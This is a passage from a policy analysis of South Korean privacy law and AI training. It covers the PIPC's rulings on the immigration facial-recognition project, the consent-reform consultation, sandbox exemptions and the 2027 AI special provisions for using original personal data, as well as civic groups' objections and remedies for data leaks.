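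The Immigration Act lets officials use biometric data "for entry inspections" and "for departure inspections". Chang and colleagues argue that this covers checking one traveller's face against that traveller's own record, but not training software to pick a face out of a crowd. The provisions they quote do not distinguish between the two, so the PIPC's reading is possible for a system that only immigration officers use. That reading is much harder to extend to helping 12 companies develop products for banks and shops.

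With the groups' help, about 20 Koreans and foreigners asked the ministry whether it had used their data. The ministry refused to tell them, claiming that it could not identify anyone from facial data alone, even though the project was meant to identify people by their faces. The applicants went to a mediation committee, which dismissed the case because the ministry had by then destroyed the training data and closed the laboratory. The groups then asked the Board of Audit and Inspection to investigate, but it found insufficient grounds.

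The complainants filed a constitutional complaint in July 2022. Chang writes in Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)* that the Constitutional Court dismissed it in early 2026, on the grounds that the project had ended and no violation of rights was continuing. The complainants had also needed to show that the companies had used the complainants' data for training, which only the state could confirm. Meanwhile, the companies had obtained intellectual property from the project and were advertising exports to the United States.

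The groups won something important, since the system never went into operation. But nobody established whether the training was constitutional, and the government could avoid the question again by ending a project and destroying the data when challenged.

The PIPC fined Scatter Lab about 100 times as much as the ministry. The amounts do not prove that it favoured the government, because only the ministry could point to a statute. The more important difference is that the PIPC decided "developing new services" did not cover a chatbot, but inspecting travellers did cover AI development by outside companies. If anything, it should have been stricter with the ministry, because people can avoid a dating app more easily than border control.

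The PIPC has since shown that it can do more than fine a company. In January 2025, it ordered Alipay to erase an algorithm for scoring customers, according to Kyoungsic Min, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Alipay had built the algorithm using the data of 40 million users, which the payment company Kakao Pay had sent to it in China. The PIPC did not order the immigration contractors to erase any algorithms.

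### Moving away from consent

In August 2026 the PIPC opened a consultation on whether Korean privacy law still depends too much on consent. The PIPC (2026) argued that the system dates from a time when an organisation collected, used and destroyed data, whereas AI developers now train on many kinds of data, which several organisations often share. It invited proposals from the public, companies, academics and civil society until 31 August, and promised a reform plan by the end of the year.

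The PIPC described four problems. People receive so many consent requests that they stop reading them. Researchers who want to share pseudonymized data with foreign partners face additional rules on transfers abroad. An AI agent that uses several other services to carry out a task might need new consent along the way. Robots, drones and smart glasses record people in situations that the existing rules do not address.

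People often consent to terms they have not fully read. At the November forum, Hwang Da-yeon, co-head of a consumer group, cited a survey in which only 51% of respondents said they read consent terms in full before deciding, and 88% said they had consented as a formality. She asked whether a company should be able to rely on consent from someone who does not know what they agreed to. But this problem could equally justify fewer and clearer consent requests, such as the separate question about AI training that Chang wants.

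The software industry would rather widen the legitimate interests ground. BSA (2026), an alliance whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, asked the PIPC to treat this ground as equal to consent and drop the words "manifestly superior". It pointed out that EU law permits such processing unless the person's interests override the company's. If the two sides' interests are evenly balanced, a company can therefore process the data under EU law but not under Korean law.

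BSA argues that Korean companies cannot predict whether they will meet the higher standard, so they ask for consent even to detect fraud or defend their networks. These are good examples because customers benefit too. AI training is a harder case. BSA says models will work less well for groups that refuse consent more often, which is a legitimate concern. However, BSA would still require consent for sensitive data and for reuse that clearly exceeds people's reasonable expectations. Kim's post about her father's stroke could fall into either category.

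The European test would also probably not give companies the certainty they want. *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), a study by the state legal research institute KLRI, concluded that relying on legitimate interests in the EU does not settle whether a particular AI project is lawful. Dropping "manifestly" would let companies win close cases, but they still would not know which cases are close.

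Speakers at the forum, which the PIPC held with the interior ministry on 1 November, proposed further changes. The head of a security company suggested replacing the separate rules for collecting data and giving them to others with a single set of rules for "processing". He doubted that current law would let a company rely on another company's legitimate interests. The secretary-general of the council of corporate privacy officers wanted the rules to vary with how easily data identify someone and how a company uses them, contrasting a phone number that criminals could use for scams with a record of someone's browsing.

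Hwang was willing to accept a broader legitimate interests ground if people could stop the use of their data at any time and have it deleted. This is a substantial concession from a consumer advocate, and Chang's institute has not made it. The condition would work for a marketing database, where the company can find and remove a person's record. For a language model, deleting the data may not be enough, so the PIPC would have to decide whether the company must also retrain the model.

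## Exemptions that allow original data, from the sandbox to the 2026 law

Pseudonymization and legitimate interests are of little help to a company that needs unaltered video or voice recordings. Self-driving software, for example, has to learn from people's posture, small movements, and position relative to cars and other objects, and blurring can remove some of this information. Until now, Korean companies that wanted to train AI on such recordings have mostly needed a temporary exemption under the regulatory sandbox. From March 2027, they will be able to ask the PIPC for approval under a permanent law.

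### How a sandbox exemption works

A company applies for an exemption when existing rules prevent it from testing a product. For many AI products, it applies to the science ministry, which can grant an exemption under a statute promoting the combination of information technology with other industries. If the product uses personal data, the PIPC is concerned with the privacy safeguards. Applicants must have reviewed and adopted such safeguards to be approved, and approval lasts two years, or four at most.

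The exemption covers only the rules and activities named in the company's designation document. 권, a patent attorney, calls it a conditional permit to experiment that gives the company no general immunity. The company's other duties under privacy, medical, consumer and copyright law remain. It must tell users that it is operating under an exemption and when the exemption ends. If it breaks the conditions, or the product endangers people's lives, health or safety, the authorities can suspend the trial or cancel the designation. The company remains liable for any damage it causes.

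### People who never applied

Three exemptions from 2026 have an obvious public benefit, but 권 points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers in the exempted recordings never applied to join an experiment.

On 6 May the science ministry exempted an AI system for treating patients with severe injuries. The system records video in a trauma room. Because many patients there are unconscious and cannot consent, the operator may record first, provided it asks for consent afterwards and de-identifies the footage. Patients who die cannot be asked, but those who survive have a real choice if a refusal leads to deletion before anyone trains a model on the footage.

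The same day, delivery robot developers gained permission to use original video to make their robots safer. Pedestrians may benefit, since a robot that predicts their movements well is less likely to hit them. But the duty to inform users does not obviously help pedestrians, because the robot's users are the people sending and receiving deliveries. A pedestrian may not know who operates the robot, let alone that its developer has an exemption.

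The third exemption, granted on 30 July, covers a service that detects phone scams by comparing a caller's voice with features of known criminals' voices. The comparison takes place on the phone, so the service can work without sending the call to the company, which probably makes its privacy risk the smallest of the three. The main danger is to an innocent caller whose voice resembles a scammer's and who may not find out why the other person hung up.

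In each case the company decides to run the experiment while other people bear much of the risk. 권 recommends that trials test limits on data collection, access and retention, false-alarm handling, and stopping criteria as thoroughly as the technology itself. That would help, but a pedestrian seeking compensation would still have to find out which company had recorded them and prove that it had harmed them.

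### The path to a permanent law

The PIPC objected to relying on the sandbox because the exemptions expire and rest on statutes meant to promote industry, which it considered an inadequate basis for protecting people's rights. It argued in its English press release, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), that the rules belonged in the general privacy law, under a regulator that specialises in data protection.

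Lawmakers from both main parties supported the exemption. Min Byung-duk of the Democratic Party introduced a bill on 31 January 2025, and Ko Dong-jin of the People Power Party introduced another on 13 March. Min is also working with Open Net to restore people's rights over pseudonymized data, so support for the exemption did not necessarily mean indifference to privacy.

The National Policy Committee merged the bills and approved the result on 14 May 2026. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee cleared it on 29 July, and the full Assembly passed it on 20 August. The government promulgated it on 8 September, and it takes effect on 9 March 2027, according to 장 (2026) in *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행* ("AI personal data exemption takes effect next March").

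### What a company has to show

The new Articles 28-12 to 28-15, the AI special provisions, let a controller use data it has already lawfully collected to develop AI or improve its performance. It needs the PIPC's approval, and it must meet three conditions:

- It would be difficult to develop the AI with anonymized or pseudonymized data.
- The controller has put in place safeguards that meet standards set by presidential decree.
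- The purpose includes promoting the public interest, protecting the interests of data subjects or third parties, or promoting social benefit, and the risk of unjustifiably infringing anyone's interests is manifestly low.

The PIPC's English press release joins two conditions, the difficulty of using altered data and the public interest, with "or", so that either would be enough. This appears to be a translation error. The release is an unofficial translation, and the Korean wording that 방 reported uses "and". The law firms Shin & Kim and Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL, *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment*, 2026) also state that a controller must meet all the conditions. Under the English wording, a company could use original data for a purely commercial product just because pseudonymization made development difficult.

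Suppose Kim Ji-woo calls her phone company about an unpaid bill and explains that her father has had a stroke. The company records the call to deal with her complaint. It later wants to use such recordings to develop software that warns customers about scams, and the software has to learn what ordinary calls sound like. The company could argue that disguising the voices would remove the tone and hesitation the software needs. Preventing fraud protects customers, so the project has a good chance of approval if the company keeps the recordings secure.

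Suppose a company wants to train software to recognise which callers might buy a more expensive plan. This should not qualify for an exemption, since the benefit goes to the company. Software that shortens calls by recognising when a customer is confused is a harder case, because it would save the company money but might also help elderly customers.

BKL advises applicants to look beyond technical improvement and business efficiency and identify a public or social value, such as safety, accessibility or lower social costs. Many ordinary commercial products have at least one of these benefits, and the purpose only has to *include* a qualifying benefit. The requirement that the risk be manifestly low may therefore restrict approvals more than the public interest requirement does.

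The provisions cover the reuse of lawfully collected data, so they do not solve every problem that companies now take to the sandbox. BKL warns that collecting new data or giving data to another company needs separate legal analysis. The trauma room operator, for example, could not rely on the provisions alone to start filming unconscious patients.

### The rules the PIPC can lift

Article 28-15 lists the parts of PIPA that the PIPC can set aside for an approved project. The following table applies them to Kim's call.

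| Articles | Ordinary rule | Possible effect of lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 and 19 | Limits on using data for new purposes or providing them to others | The company can use a billing call to train AI |
| 20 and 20-2 | Duties to tell people where data came from and how a company uses them | Kim may receive no individual notice |
| 23, 24 and 24-2 | Limits on sensitive data and official identification numbers | The company can keep what she said about her father's health in the training data |
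| 25 and 25-2 | Limits on fixed and mobile cameras | None for a phone call, but important for street video |
| 28-8 | Restrictions on using contractors abroad | A foreign contractor can process the recording more easily |

Approval does not automatically remove all these protections. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee added wording to make clear that the PIPC must decide which rules to lift in each case. The PIPC could, for example, let the phone company use the recordings for a new purpose but still require it to notify customers.

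The right to stop processing under Article 37 is not on the list, so Kim may have stronger rights over her original recording than over a pseudonymized version. But the phone company could argue that the AI special provisions trigger the exception for processing specially provided for by statute. The law would be clearer if it addressed this conflict.

### Review before and after approval

For projects with greater risks, such as those involving health data or identification numbers, the company must submit a risk assessment before the PIPC decides. BKL expects the assessment to cover discrimination and bias as well as privacy. The PIPC can attach conditions to its approval.

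The PIPC will form an expert committee and decide on new kinds of projects within 30 days, and on projects similar to ones it has already dealt with within 15. It allows 60 days for a prior adequacy review.

The faster procedure is available when a technology or service is substantially identical or similar to an earlier one in content, method or form. It is reasonable not to repeat the same technical analysis, but two speech models can work in the same way while learning from very different calls. If the PIPC has approved a model trained on questions about phone bills, it should not treat a model trained on calls to a suicide helpline as a similar case. The rules for the faster procedure should require the PIPC to compare the data and the people it concerns, as well as the software.

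A company must describe the purpose and type of use in its privacy policy. After deciding on an application, the PIPC must publish the applicant's name, the main points it reviewed and a summary of any risk assessment. Korean law requires less disclosure when a company pseudonymizes its customers' data for its own research. But this disclosure comes only after the PIPC has decided, too late for the public to influence the conditions.

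The PIPC must then check periodically that the company is complying. It must stop all processing of the personal data if the company obtained approval dishonestly, does not meet the legal requirements, breaks a condition or fails without good reason to start within six months. It must also stop the processing if changed circumstances make the project's purpose clearly impossible to achieve. But stopping the processing would not necessarily remove Kim's voice from a model already trained on it.

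The PIPC published a draft decree with more detailed rules on 23 November 2026. 박 (2026) reported in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* ("Companies to name a responsible person when using personal data for AI development") that companies would have to appoint someone responsible for the data and destroy it once they no longer needed it. High-risk projects would require a prior risk assessment and strict control over access and use.

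The duty to destroy data is useful for a project with a clear end. But since the law counts performance improvement as AI development, a company could keep saying it needs the recordings unless the PIPC sets an end date in its approval.

### The groups' campaign

The groups had opposed the use of original data well before the vote. In December 2025 the National AI Strategy Committee published a draft national action plan for AI. On 4 January 2026 the Digital Justice Network, PSPD, Minbyun's Digital Information Committee and the Institute for Digital Rights responded with a 41-page submission, joined by trade unions, consumer groups and women's organisations. They presented it to journalists four days later.

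In their press notice, the groups objected that the plan assumed the law would be changed to allow the use of personal data and government-held information in original form to advance the technology of a few AI companies. They said the plan disregarded data protection principles and people's right to control their own information, and provided neither adequate remedies for people affected by AI nor democratic oversight.

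On 13 August, a week before the Assembly vote, Lee (2026) reported in *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage* that civic groups were still campaigning in a last attempt to stop the bill.

The January objections were to a broader government plan, but they also apply to the law. The complaint about control over personal information is the strongest. When the Constitutional Court upheld the use of pseudonymized data without consent, it relied partly on the fact that such data no longer identify anyone by themselves. Original data do identify people, so anyone defending the AI special provisions in court would need a different argument.

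The PIPC responds that it will examine each project, require stronger safeguards and approve the use of original data only where altered data are inadequate and the project serves a public or social need. These conditions could make the use much safer, but they do not give people control over their data, because the PIPC decides for them.

A robot operator cannot get consent from everyone on a busy street, and people who refused would still appear in footage of others. But Kim's phone company knows who its customers are and can send them a message. The PIPC has the power to impose conditions, so it could require advance notice and a chance to opt out whenever a company can readily contact people. That would address much of the objection while still letting companies use street video, but the law does not require these steps.

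The claim that the policy serves a few AI companies is partly right. The special provisions cover data that the applicant already has, so they favour organisations with large stores of recordings. A start-up with a better scam detector but no customers may gain little from them. However, hospitals and public institutions can apply too, and a small developer might benefit from a clear procedure.

The groups' demand for democratic oversight is also justified. If the PIPC had to publish applications and allow a short period for comments before deciding on them, patients or customers could point out risks that the applicant had missed. The PIPC would probably need more than 30 days for this, at least for the most sensitive projects.

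### Who supervises the supervisor?

Kyoungsic Min, an outside analyst, also argues in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* that the amendment gives the PIPC decisions about data use that accountable companies previously made within enforceable limits. He asks, "Who supervises the supervisor?" Shin & Kim likewise call the scheme a de facto permit system, but they don't object to it and advise companies to prepare their applications.

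The worry is that the PIPC will find it hard to police a use it has approved. If it discovers that a project never met the legal conditions, it may have to admit that its own review was inadequate. Complaints about the project would go to the same office. The PIPC has also publicly committed to helping AI developers. In July 2026 it announced the exemption alongside a support scheme to reduce their legal uncertainty.

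The combination of roles is not unusual. Medicines regulators approve drugs and later withdraw them, and they often know more about the product because they reviewed it. The PIPC also rightly points out that under the sandbox, a ministry responsible for developing the technology industry grants the exemption. A privacy regulator with a legal duty of independence is better placed to make that decision, and it can now apply the same standards to every industry.

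The sandbox involves at least one other authority and its exemptions expire, whereas the new law concentrates approval, supervision and enforcement in the PIPC. The duty to publish its decisions will help outsiders notice a bad one, but won't necessarily enable them to challenge it. A person asking a court to overturn an approval might have to prove that the company used their data, which was one of the obstacles in the airport facial recognition case. Letting a different body hear objections would address Min's concern more directly than asking the PIPC to review its own decisions.

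### Compensation when data leak

Allowing companies to use more original data also increases the harm a leak could do. A leaked voice recording can identify someone in a way that a leaked row labelled K7Q2 usually cannot. In December 2025, after large breaches at SK Telecom, KT, Lotte Card and Coupang, the groups asked for a better way to compensate victims.

On 15 December, a parliamentary subcommittee approved raising the maximum fine for large breaches from 3% to 10% of a company's revenue. It left out the groups' main demand, to let people seek damages through collective actions under Article 51 of PIPA. In the joint statement published by Open Net Korea, the groups also objected that collective actions already require an attempt at collective mediation, and that too few organisations qualify to bring them. According to the groups, Korea, Switzerland and Türkiye are the only OECD members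 without collective redress that includes damages.

The SK Telecom breach shows why people would need to act together. The PIPC's fine comes to less than 5,900 won per affected user. Even if all of it had gone to them, few would have sued individually for that amount. Individuals also have difficulty proving negligence when a company claims it took proper care, as Asia Business Daily noted in its report on a 2026 bill to make compensation more effective.

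Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* reports that the Assembly passed the higher fines for repeated or serious violations on 12 February 2026. The fines, which took effect on 11 September, may give companies a stronger reason to protect original data, but they do not address the groups' complaint about compensation.

In July the government proposed another approach, consent decisions, which would let a company responsible for a data leak avoid legal penalties by offering adequate compensation and measures to prevent another leak (이, 2026, *정부, 개인정보 유츨사고에 동의의결제 도입 추진*, "Government seeks consent decisions for data leaks"). Victims might receive compensation sooner than through a lawsuit, but the company would negotiate the amount with the authorities. Without a collective action for damages, victims would have little leverage if they thought the offer too low.
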